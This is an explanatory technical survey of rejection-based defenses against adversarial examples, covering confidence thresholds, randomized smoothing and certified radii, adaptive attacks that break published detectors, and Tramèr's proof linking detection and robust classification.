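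| Neural rejection (2017) | Distance to training data in the last layer | No, only add an SVM | About 2.1 times the network's time in total |
| Deep neural rejection (2020) | Distance to training data in three layers | No, only add four SVMs | About 14 times in total |
| FADER (2022) | Distance to a few learned reference points | No, only add RBF networks | About 1.04 times (one layer) or 4 times (three layers) in total |
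| CCAT (2020) | Highest label probability, trained to fall under attack | Yes | None |
| ATRO (2020) | Output of a learned rejection function | Yes | One more function to evaluate |
| Boundary distance (2019) | Whether a small attack changes the label | No, if the network is already robust | A full attack |
| CARL (2019) | Probability of an "abstain" output | Yes | Almost none |
| Coupled metrics (2021) | Confidence and estimated true-label probability | Yes | A small additional network |

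Methods that retrain the network do most of their computation during training, where every step includes an attack. Methods that leave the network unchanged are easier to add to an existing system, but they need extra computation for every input.

Pang and colleagues also compared several of the trained methods on the same architecture under the usual L∞ budget. Accuracy on accepted attacked images was 58.21% for their own method, 57.30% for a confidence threshold on an adversarially trained network, 51.68% for CCAT, 51.67% for CARL and 36.04% for ATRO. The plain threshold thus beat three methods built specifically for rejection, although Pang and colleagues tuned the competing methods themselves, and the attacks were aimed only at the label, not at the rejection rule. CCAT had the highest accuracy on accepted clean images, at 92.44%, and did better than the plain threshold when the attack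 budget was doubled.

The robust networks that rejection thresholds are applied to have improved a great deal since 2021. The best method in the 2021 comparison reached 58.52% accuracy on only the images it accepted, while today's best CIFAR-10 model correctly labels 73.71% of images under AutoAttack without rejecting any.

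## How do added noise and repeated sampling lead a classifier to abstain?

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label, or abstains (⊥) if the vote is too close. Unlike a confidence threshold, it can give a proven distance around each input within which no attack can change the winning label. Most later work builds on the version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

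### Noise in training and noise at test time

Developers can add noise during training or when the classifier is in use. Noise augmentation adds it to the training images, which keep their correct labels. This produces an ordinary classifier that gives every image one label and never abstains. Repeated sampling makes N copies of each input, adds different random noise to each copy, and collects a label for each. The system can then abstain when the vote among the N labels is close.

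The noise is Gaussian, and its standard deviation σ sets how far a typical color value moves. Cohen and colleagues scale color values from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.25 corresponds to about 64 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. If f is the original classifier and η the noise, the smoothed classifier g is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big]$$

In words, g returns the label that f is most likely to assign to a noisy copy of x. Nobody can compute the probability of each label exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates these probabilities from the N votes.

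Smoothing needs noise augmentation because the noise is much larger than the attack. Across the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical L2 length of 0.25 × √3,072, or about 13.9, which is about 28 times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Noise this large masks a small perturbation, but it also produces images unlike anything in an ordinary training set. A network trained without such images can't be relied on to label them correctly.

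Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, measured the effect of training with added noise on language models that sort records of network connections into normal traffic and types of attack. Without the noise, LLaMA3-8B gave a correct label with a small guaranteed margin to 20.6% of the records in one dataset. Guessing among the four classes would get 25% right. Training with noise raised LLaMA3-8B's figure to 76%, and raised Qwen3-8B's from 14.4% to 68% on the same data.

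### The certified radius

Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most likely label, A, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every perturbation with an L2 length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 0.84 for p = 0.8 and about −1.28 for p = 0.1.

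Suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 80% of noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Then R = 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28) = 0.53, so no attack within the usual L2 budget of 0.5 can stop "cat" from being the most likely label.

The proof is easiest to follow with only two labels. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attack δ shifts the whole cloud. f labels 80% of the original cloud "cat", but nobody knows where in the cloud the other 20% lies. In the worst case, all of it lies on the side toward which the attacker moves, behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The share of "cat" after the attack is then

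$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

With σ = 0.5, "cat" keeps at least 67% of the cloud after a perturbation of length 0.2, and its share can't fall to 50% until the perturbation reaches length 0.42. Any other classifier that starts with 80% keeps at least as large a share, so the bound holds for every network, regardless of its training. If only p_A and p_B are known, no better bound is possible, because the real classifier could be the worst-case one.

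The 0.42 is smaller than the 0.53 above because it is calculated as if "dog" had all of the remaining 20%. Many systems make this assumption, which shortens the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the short formula is useless when p_A is 50% or less. The full formula still gives a radius of 0.10 if "cat" has 45% and "dog" has 30%, but it needs reliable estimates for several labels at once. The standard correction for this divides the permitted error probability by the number of labels, which makes the estimates very cautious for ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Delattre and colleagues group the rare labels and divide only by the number of groups.

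### What a larger σ does

Doubling σ doubles the radius only if p_A stays the same, and p_A changes because more noise hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate CIFAR-10 network for each noise level and estimated the probabilities from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The table gives the share of images that each network labeled correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated length. The last column is calculated from their formula, assuming all 100,000 copies get the same label.

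| σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Largest radius possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 8% | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 14% | 3.81 |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 0.50 lowers clean accuracy by 11 percentage points and adds almost no accuracy at radius 0.5. The extra noise helps only against larger attacks. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.00. These are averages, and some classes can lose much more accuracy than others.

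The zeros in the table come from the limited number of copies. Even if all N copies get the same label, p_A could be below 1. At an error probability of α, the lower bound on p_A is then α^(1/N). For α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is 1.5σ with 100 copies, 2.5σ with 1,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000.

### When the vote is too close

A system that needs only a label, without a radius, can use far fewer copies. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

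1. Make N noisy copies of the input and classify each one.
2. Take the two labels with the most votes, and call their counts n_A and n_B.
3. Compute how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each of the n_A + n_B votes were a fair coin toss. This is the p-value of a two-sided binomial test.
4. Return the leading label if the p-value is at most α. Otherwise return ⊥.

The test is two-sided because the system picks the leading label only after counting the votes, and either label could have come out ahead if both were equally likely. The procedure returns a label other than g(x) with probability at most α, but g(x) itself may not be the true label.

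With α = 0.001 and ten copies, the system always abstains. If all ten votes go to the same label, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 0.00195, which is still too high. Eleven out of eleven is enough. For larger numbers, when only two labels appear, the exact requirements are:

| Noisy copies | Votes needed | Share of votes | p-value | p-value with one vote fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 100% | 0.00098 | 0.012 |
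| 100 | 67 | 67% | 0.00087 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 553 | 55.3% | 0.00089 | 0.0011 |
| 10,000 | 5,166 | 51.66% | 0.00093 | 0.001001 |

When there are more than two labels, the top label doesn't need a majority. If "cat" gets 42 of 100 votes, "dog" gets 14 and the other 44 are split among labels with fewer votes each, the test compares only 42 with 14. The p-value is about 0.0002, so the system returns "cat".

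### What more copies do to abstention

For α = 0.001, the leading class's share has to exceed one half by about 1.645/√N, so using a hundred times as many copies reduces that margin to a tenth of its size. With unlimited copies, the system would abstain only on exact ties.

The same thing happens to attacked inputs. Suppose 60% of the noisy copies of a clean cat picture are labeled "cat", and 60% of the noisy copies of an attacked cat picture are labeled "dog". With 100 copies, the system abstains on each picture about 91% of the time. With 1,000, it abstains about 0.1% of the time, so it nearly always labels the clean picture correctly and the attacked one wrongly. If an attacker gets 90% of the copies labeled "dog", the system hardly ever abstains, even with 100 copies.

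This kind of abstention therefore reflects uncertainty about the vote and doesn't detect attacks. A developer who adds noisy copies to make the system more reliable also makes it less likely to reject an attacked image.

Cohen and colleagues measured the effect on clean ImageNet images, using noise with σ = 0.25. The error rates among images the classifier labeled are calculated from their figures.

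| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among labeled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 30% |

When the number of copies rose from 100 to 10,000, abstentions fell by 11 percentage points, of which four became correct labels and seven became wrong ones. Close votes are wrong more often than clear ones, so abstaining on them lowers the error rate a little. But using few copies is a clumsy way to reject close votes, because the result partly depends on chance. A developer can instead require a minimum share of the votes. Readers also can't tell from the total abstention rate whether extra copies narrow or widen the gap between groups of people.

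An attacker can also try to make the classifier abstain. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius may bring p_A down to just above one half. The most likely label is still correct, as the proof guarantees, but the samples are nearly tied, so the system often returns ⊥. This abstention counts as a failure only when measuring robust accuracy.

### Abstaining when the certificate is too small

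For certification, Cohen and colleagues use a different test. The system picks the likely leading label from a small sample, then draws a larger sample and computes a lower bound b on p_A that has probability at most α of being wrong. If b is above one half, the system returns the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(b). Otherwise it abstains. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the label "cat", b is about 0.867, so with σ = 0.5 the system certifies a radius of about 0.56. If p_A were known to be exactly 0.9, the certified radius would be 0.64.

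The prediction procedure labels the picture with 42 votes for "cat", but the picture gets no certificate because 42% is below one half, and more noisy copies wouldn't help.

A developer can go further and accept a label only if its certified radius is at least some required length r. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, describe this as the standard way to use a certificate. The system applies this test to every input it receives, attacked or not. If the attacker can move an image by at most r, the clean original lies within r of the received version. So if the received version has a certified radius of at least r, the smoothed classifier is guaranteed to give the original the same label.

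Drawing more noisy copies doesn't prevent this kind of abstention. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, p_A must be at least Φ(1), or 84%, so the system abstains on a picture whose p_A is 70% however many copies it draws.

Requiring a radius of 0.5 lowers the clean accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5 from 66% to 43%. With this requirement, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can cause an accepted wrong label on at most 34% of images, the ones that the system didn't label correctly even without it. Without the requirement, the guarantee covers only the 43% of images that are labelled correctly with a radius of at least 0.5, so the attacker might succeed on up to 57%. Laidlaw and Feizi's boundary-distance rule makes the same trade-off at the full budget, but it relies on an attack to find the boundary, whereas smoothing gives a proven minimum distance, apart from the small error probability α.

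An attacker can still force rejections. A perturbation of length 0.5 can reduce the certified radius by up to 0.5, so only images that start with a radius of at least 1.0 are sure to keep both their label and the required certificate. For this network, 22% of the test images start with a radius that large.

### Choosing which features receive noise

An attacker on a network can't change every feature that an intrusion detector uses. Li divides the features of a connection into those the attacker sets directly, such as packet sizes and the destination port, those the attacker can influence only through sustained behavior, and those that depend on the remote computer or the network. In the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset, the attacker directly controls 14 of 25 features. Li proposes adding noise only to those 14, both in training and at test time. The proof still holds, but the guarantee covers only changes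 to those features.

Li used 200 noisy copies of each record and α = 0.001. The system abstained when the lower bound on p_A was one half or less, so a label needed at least 123 of the 200 votes. The test set had 160 records, 40 from each class. With σ = 0.25, LLaMA3-8B abstained on 68% of these records when all 25 features received the same noise, and on 8% when only the 14 controllable features did.

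The comparison exaggerates the benefit of choosing the right features. Li had trained the model with noise on the 14 features only, so its votes scattered when the other 11 were noisy too. When Li trained another copy with noise on all features and tested it in the same way, the share of records with a correct label and a certified radius of at least 0.05 rose from 4% to 57%. With noise on the 14 features only, the share was 76%. The same comparison for Qwen3-8B gave 64% against 68%. On the dataset HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B did better with noise on all features, at 99% against 82%.

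Li also took the models trained with noise on all features and restricted the test noise to a subset. The models averaged 70.0% with noise on the features that an attacker controls and 72.0% with noise on random subsets of the same size. Most of the drop from 68% to 8% seems to come from matching the test noise to the training noise. Restricting the noise to controllable features is still sensible, because a certificate for a random subset would cover the wrong features.

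Results on a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, fit this explanation. LLaMA3-8B abstained on 78% of its records even with the restricted noise. Li had trained the model on two noisy copies of each example, and with four copies abstention fell to 12%. The same change doubled abstention on CIC-IDS-2018 from 8% to 16%, so it doesn't help on every dataset.

Using more test copies, and so more votes, helped less than better training. In a separate run, Li raised the number of copies from 200 to 1,000. For LLaMA3-8B on HIKARI-2021, abstention fell from 9.2% to 4.2%, and the share of records with a correct label and a radius of at least 0.05 rose from 81.7% to 85.8%. For Qwen3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018, abstention fell from 23.1% to 17.5%, but that share rose only from 67.5% to 68.1%.

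### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance from the received input to the nearest input with a different label. It doesn't show that the label is correct or that nobody has altered the input. If an attacker exceeds the budget and gets 90% of noisy copies wrongly labeled "dog", a system with σ = 0.5 can certify that label with a radius of up to 0.64. Attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie near a boundary, but Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. They consider a missing certificate the only signal that is currently both reliable and useful.

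They also point out that the attacker may use a different distance measure from the one certified. A certified L2 radius of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image covers all L∞ changes only up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The usual L∞ budget is 8 steps, which would require an L2 radius of 1.74. Even at 1.5, none of the four networks in the table above certified more than 14% of images. The problem is smaller with fewer features. To cover an L∞ budget of 0.05 on the 14 controllable features of CIC-IDS-2018, Li needed an L2 radius of 0.187. The restricted method certified the correct label at that radius on 69.4% of records for LLaMA3-8B and 55.0% for Qwen3-8B. Rotating or shifting an image can change it by more than either kind of budget allows.

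Certificates can help an attacker who sees them, because they reveal where searching is pointless. Cullen and colleagues therefore want developers to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users careless about other defenses. They offer no experiment to support this prediction. Their technical point is stronger, because the guarantee depends on a limit on the attacker that the defender can't verify from the input. If the limit holds, requiring a certified radius protects the answer that the smoothed classifier would have given to the clean input.

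### The cost of repeated sampling

Every noisy copy requires a full run of the network. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image, each with 100,000 copies. Predicting an ImageNet label from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. The runs are independent, so a developer can spread them across many graphics processors, but the total computation stays the same. Using fewer copies reduces the computation but can lower accuracy. In *Robust Privacy* (2026), Jin, Zhang and colleagues used smoothing to hide personal details about the input, and found that accuracy rose with the number of copies at a fixed noise level.

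Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of this work with a test that needs little computation, in its simplest form a confidence threshold. They set the threshold on a sample of unlabeled clean inputs and use the mathematics of smoothing to extend the result to attacked ones. On average over future inputs, the probability that the test approves an input whose label an attack has changed is guaranteed to be at most 5%.

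They tested it on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and a required radius of 0.14. Ordinary smoothing ran the network 2,000 times per image and certified 70.06% of images. The quick test used 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label, and approved 56.11%. When the system also computed the full certificate for images that the quick test rejected, it approved 72.35% of all images, with an average of 829 runs per image.

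The saving is possible because the guarantee is weaker. An ordinary certificate applies to the particular image being classified, apart from a small chance of sampling error. The 5% limit applies on average over all inputs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues state that it need not hold within any one class or subpopulation.

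## Do rejection defenses hold against attackers who know how they work?

Most rejection defenses do not hold against attackers who know how they work. A detector, the part of a system that decides whether to reject an input, may catch nearly every adversarial example from a standard attack but almost none from an attacker who takes the rejection rule into account. Many published detection rates come from tests with standard attacks.

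### Why a fixed attack says little

Standard attacks are designed only to cause a wrong label, and the images they produce tend to share side effects of the method that a detector can pick up. One detector from 2019 added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the label scores shifted too much. This worked on standard attacks because they tend to leave an image either very close to the decision boundary or with abnormally high confidence.

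An adversarial example can be misclassified with ordinary confidence and have ordinary resistance to noise. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) searched for such examples in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell from a claimed 71.4% to 0%, so the detector rejected attacked images less often than clean ones. They state the general problem as an informal theorem that, for any given attack, there is a non-robust defense that stops it.

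An attacker who knows the defense can search for an image that is both misclassified and accepted, but it is hard to know whether a test has searched well enough. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain that the usual test optimizes a weighted sum of these two goals. If the weight is wrong, the search may use up the perturbation budget on making the image look harmless while the label stays correct. The attack then fails because the search was poor, but the researcher concludes that the detector is good.

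Fooling the classifier and evading the detector can be conflicting goals for an attacker. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) examined 1,000 adversarial examples. On 99.8% of them, the direction that most increased the classifier's error worked against lowering one of the detector's two scores. A detector can therefore make an attack harder, but researchers disagree about how much.

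*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, gives the usual standard for a fair test. The attacker designs the attack after the defender has fully specified the defense, and only the threat model limits what the attacker may do. If the defender changes the defense, the test starts again with an attack on the new version.

### The re-tests

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors proposed in seven papers over the previous year. They considered an attacker who doesn't know there is a detector, one who knows its design and how it was trained but has no access to the finished detector, and one who knows everything about it. The fully informed attacker got past all ten. Five detectors made the classifier no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple datasets.

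Two of the proposals trained a network to recognize adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, these detectors caught 98.5% and 98% of the examples made by the attacker who didn't know about them. The informed attacker succeeded every time, and the changes to the images were only 10 to 13% larger in L2 distance than those needed without a detector. Carlini and Wagner found that detectors built from a second neural network, or from extra layers, were the least effective.

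The most resistant detector used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network. It ran the network about 30 times on each image, with different parts switched off, and rejected the image if the outputs varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack got past it 40% of the time, and a revised attack did so 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the revised attack needed changes about five times as large as before, but they were still invisible.

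Researchers responded by testing their own defenses against informed attackers. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then re-tested thirteen recent defenses from the leading machine learning conferences, including some detectors, and got past every one. For twelve of the defenses, the researchers who had proposed them confirmed the results.

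One of the thirteen resembles the 2026 verifier discussed below. An ordinary classifier chose a label, and a separate, adversarially trained detector for that label then had to accept the image. The original tests overstated the defense's robustness because they attacked the detectors for all the wrong labels, when only the detector for the predicted label mattered. Tramèr and colleagues had at first expected the defense to hold, because its design was simple and the tests seemed sensible. When they corrected the tests, robust accuracy with detection fell from 30% to 11% at a false rejection rate of 5%. A second version, which used the detectors to choose the label, fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without a detector.

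Bryniarski and colleagues re-tested four more detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the wrong label the attacker chose and passed the detector. The first three detectors ran on CIFAR-10 and the last on ImageNet.

| What the detector examines | Success rate as published | Re-test, L∞ budget 0.01, 5% false rejections | Re-test, L∞ budget 8/255, 5% false rejections | Re-test, L∞ budget 8/255, 50% false rejections |
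|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of a decoy pattern planted in training | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Activity in the network's dense layers | At most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Disagreement with a second classifier | At most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Differences between neighboring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

The last column is the most damaging because most attacks got through even when the detector rejected half of all clean images, which would make it useless in practice. The result for neighboring pixels is a little less direct than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues had to rebuild that detector in a simplified form.

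### Detectors since then

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defenses and informed attacks break them. Newer papers tend to report the weaknesses of their own defenses. Yun and colleagues' detector checks whether an image's representations in the network's layers are consistent with one another, and whether small changes to the image disturb the output too much. It had an AUC of 99.99% against standard AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than chance.

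Yun and colleagues then attacked the classifier and the detector together at the usual L∞ budget. At a false rejection rate of 5%, the system withstood the attack on only 21 to 23% of the images that the classifier had labeled correctly before the attack. It had withstood Bryniarski and colleagues' attack on 34%, so testing with that attack alone would have made the detector look about 50% more robust.

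The same detector's figure rose to more than 93% when an adversarially trained classifier replaced the ordinary one. There are reasons to doubt such an extraordinary result. The figure hardly changed when the threshold did, and Yun and colleagues list stronger attacks on the detector as future work. Tramèr's 2022 paper also gives a theoretical reason to be suspicious of detection results this good.

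### A verifier trained against informed attacks

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains the detector against informed attacks from the start. A fixed classifier with ordinary training chooses the label, and a second network, the verifier, must confirm it. Both are ResNet-18 networks in the main experiments, and the verifier begins as a copy of the classifier.

During training, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attack each image within the L∞ budget of 8/255. The attack pushes the classifier toward a particular wrong label and the verifier away from the true one. It also pushes the classifier's internal activity toward that of a real image of the wrong class. For this, they record an "activation signature" for each class, which consists of up to 256 activation values that best separate real members of the class from adversarial examples aimed at it. The verifier learns to give the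 attacked image its original label and to agree with the classifier on clean images.

In use, the signatures are no longer necessary. If the classifier gives image x the label ŷ, and the verifier assigns that label the probability π(ŷ | x), the system computes

$$A(x)=1-\pi(\hat y\mid x)$$

and rejects the image when A(x) reaches the threshold for ŷ. Suppose the classifier labels a picture "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 30%. Then A is 0.7, and the system rejects the picture if the threshold for "dog" is 0.6. Each label has its own threshold, which a separate set of clean images determines so that the system rejects about 5% of the images with that predicted label (whether such thresholds make rejection fairer is a separate matter). On the test images, the overall false rejection rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%.

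Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared the verifier with four detectors that use the fixed classifier, and attacked each one using knowledge of its score. The four were a confidence detector, a detector based on distance from the training data, an energy detector, which combines the scores of all the labels, and an activation detector, a simple classifier that uses the network's internal activity. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that each detector accepted, averaged over three training runs. SVHN contains house numbers, and STL-10 contains larger photographs than CIFAR-10.

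| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, L∞ attack (budget 8/255) | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, L2 attack (budget 3.0) | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |
| Confidence, L∞ attack | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy, L∞ attack | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Distance, L∞ attack | 100.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Activation, L∞ attack | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% |

The four older detectors offer almost no protection. On CIFAR-10 their AUCs were all about 3% or less, meaning they nearly always rated attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. The verifier does much better, but it still accepts more than half of the successful attacks.

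Nearly all of the improvement comes from training against informed attacks. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, the share of adversarial examples accepted rose from 53.8% to 99.8% without this training. A second network trained without such attacks provides almost no protection against them, much as Carlini and Wagner found in 2017.

The signatures made detection slightly worse. The verifier accepted 57.2% of successful L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 with signatures and 51.1% without them. However, the signatures improved its accuracy on clean images.

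Two further L∞ attacks not used in the verifier's training gave almost the same results as the first, between 57.1% and 57.5% on CIFAR-10. Vashagh and Razavi-Far take this as a sign that the verifier has learned something common to different attacks. The evidence is weaker than it looks because all three attacks have the same budget and the same two goals, and one of them ends with the method used in training.

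The L2 result is worse, partly because the attack could make larger changes. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change within the L∞ budget of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74, while the L2 attack could go up to 3.0. The verifier failed just as badly on SVHN, whose images are the same size. STL-10 images are originally 96 × 96 pixels, so an L∞ change of 8/255 can have an L2 length of up to 5.2. The L2 budget of 3.0 is smaller than that, and on this dataset the verifier accepted only 37.6% of the attacks. This pattern suggests that the size of the change matters at least as much as its type, but separating the two would require an experiment with matched sizes.

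### What the 57% means

The 57% is a share of the attacks that had already fooled the classifier, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept 1,000 successful adversarial examples for each test and discarded the failed ones. Subtracting 57 from 100 therefore doesn't give robust accuracy.

The classifier labels about 93% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and across all the experiments the attacks fooled it on 96.4% to nearly 100% of the images tested. If 57% of those successes pass the verifier, the attacker gets a wrong label accepted on 55 to 57% of the correctly classified images. Robust accuracy with detection is then roughly 40 to 42% at most. It may be much lower, because each attack targeted only one of the nine wrong labels and a real attacker could try them all. Plain robust accuracy is at most about 3%, since the classifier itself has no defense.

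According to Tramèr and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 has a robust accuracy of over 40% without rejecting anything. The verifier system's plain robust accuracy is near zero, but it keeps the clean accuracy of an ordinary classifier, apart from the false rejections. On the same 2,000 clean images, the classifier was right on 93.4% and the verifier on 85.7%. The classifier assigns the labels, so the verifier's extra errors can cause rejections but never wrong labels.

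Those extra errors may also help the attacker. On at least 7.7% of clean images, the classifier is right and the verifier ranks another label first. The system rejects only about 5.6% of clean images, so it must accept at least 2% of them even though the verifier disagrees with a correct label. Keeping false rejections that low requires some lenient thresholds, which let an attacked image through even when the verifier would have labeled it differently. A more accurate verifier would allow stricter thresholds at the same false rejection rate.

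All of these figures come from attacks that Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed themselves. The similar design from 2020 lost almost two thirds of its claimed robustness when outsiders tested it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far have released their code, which makes an independent test easier. Seven of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined had no public code.

### Reading a claimed detection rate

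Four questions help to show what a published figure is worth:

- **What did the attacker know?** The labels are inconsistent. For Carlini and Wagner, a "limited-knowledge" attacker knows how the detector works but doesn't have the finished detector. For Yun and colleagues, a "limited knowledge" attacker doesn't know how it works at all. Sotgiu (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, calls an attacker who is unaware of the defense "black-box", and found that rejection helped most in that case. If an informed attack does no better than an uninformed one, the informed attack was probably badly designed.
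- **Which distance measure and budget?** One detector that Yun and colleagues tested for comparison withstood an informed attack on 88% of images at an L∞ budget of 0.01 and on 14% at 8/255. A result for one measure may not carry over to another, and the budgets may differ in size as well.
- **How many clean images does the system reject?** In the harshest version of their own attack, Yun and colleagues' detector withstood it on 21% of images at a false rejection rate of 5%, on 44% at 25% and on 69% at 50%. An AUC averages over all possible thresholds and hides this choice. The stated rate also holds only while new images resemble the ones that set the threshold.
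- **What is the percentage a share of?** Let C be the share of clean images that the classifier labels correctly before any rejection, a the share of those on which the attack causes a wrong label, and b the share of those wrong labels that the detector accepts. Then robust accuracy with detection is at most C(1 − ab). Suppose C is 90% and the detector catches half of all successful attacks, so b is 50%. If the attack fools the classifier on every image, the limit is 45%. If the classifier is robust enough that a is only 40%, the limit is 72%, with exactly the same detection rate.

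## Is it easier to reject an attacked input than to classify it?

Tramèr proved in 2022 that rejecting an attacked input has only a limited advantage over classifying it in the usual setting, where the attacker can make any change up to size ε, even though a system that rejects an input doesn't need to find the correct label. The proof converts any system that rejects or correctly labels every input changed by up to ε into an ordinary classifier that correctly labels every input changed by up to ε/2. That classifier may be far too slow to use, but researchers can use the theorem to check whether a claimed detection rate is plausible. In some other settings, abstaining provably gives protection that no ordinary classifier can.

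### Turning a detector into a classifier

In this theorem, a detector is a complete system that returns either a label or ⊥. Let f be a detector and g the classifier that Tramèr constructs from it. Write R₀ for the error on clean inputs, with rejections counted as errors. Then

$$R_0(g)\le R_0(f),\qquad R_{\varepsilon/2}(g)\le R^{\mathrm{rej}}_{\varepsilon}(f)$$

The classifier makes no more errors on clean inputs than the detector. Its robust error at distance ε/2 is no higher than the detector's robust error with detection at distance ε. The classifier handles an input x̂ in three steps:

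1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose that inputs are numbers, class A is at 0 and class B is at 10. A detector labels an input only if it is within 1 of either point, and rejects everything else. It is robust at ε = 8, because an attacker who starts at 0 can get only as far as 8, and label B begins at 9.

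If the attacker moves an input from 0 to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds points the detector accepts only between 0 and 1, and correctly returns A. The same search works for every change up to 4. If the attacker moves the input from 0 to 6, the classifier searches from 2 to 10, finds only points labeled B, and wrongly returns B. The detector would still reject the input at 6, because it can withstand changes twice as large as the classifier can.

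The general proof follows the same path. Take a clean input x with label y on which the detector is robust at distance ε. The detector then labels x correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels everything within ε of x. The attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, it must give the label y. If it rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, since x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find another accepted input x′ instead, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from x:

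$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

The detector therefore also gives x′ the label y. So the classifier is robust at ε/2 on every input where the detector is robust at ε. On clean inputs, the classifier gives the same label as the detector whenever the detector gives one, so it is right at least as often as the detector.

Engineers use the same idea to correct errors in transmitted data. Suppose a sender transmits either 000 or 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one codeword into the other. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearest codeword, so 010 becomes 000. In general, a code that can detect k errors can correct k/2. In Tramèr's construction, clean inputs correspond to codewords and attacked inputs to damaged messages.

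### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, Tramèr constructs a detector that is robust at ε. The detector runs the classifier on x̂ and then searches for an input within ε/2 of x̂ that the classifier labels differently. If there is one, the detector rejects x̂. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label for x̂.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε and the detector accepts the result, x̂, with a wrong label. Everything within ε/2 of x̂ must then have the same wrong label, including the midpoint between x and x̂. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier wasn't robust on x in the first place. (The proof needs a midpoint, which always exists for L∞ and L2 distances.)

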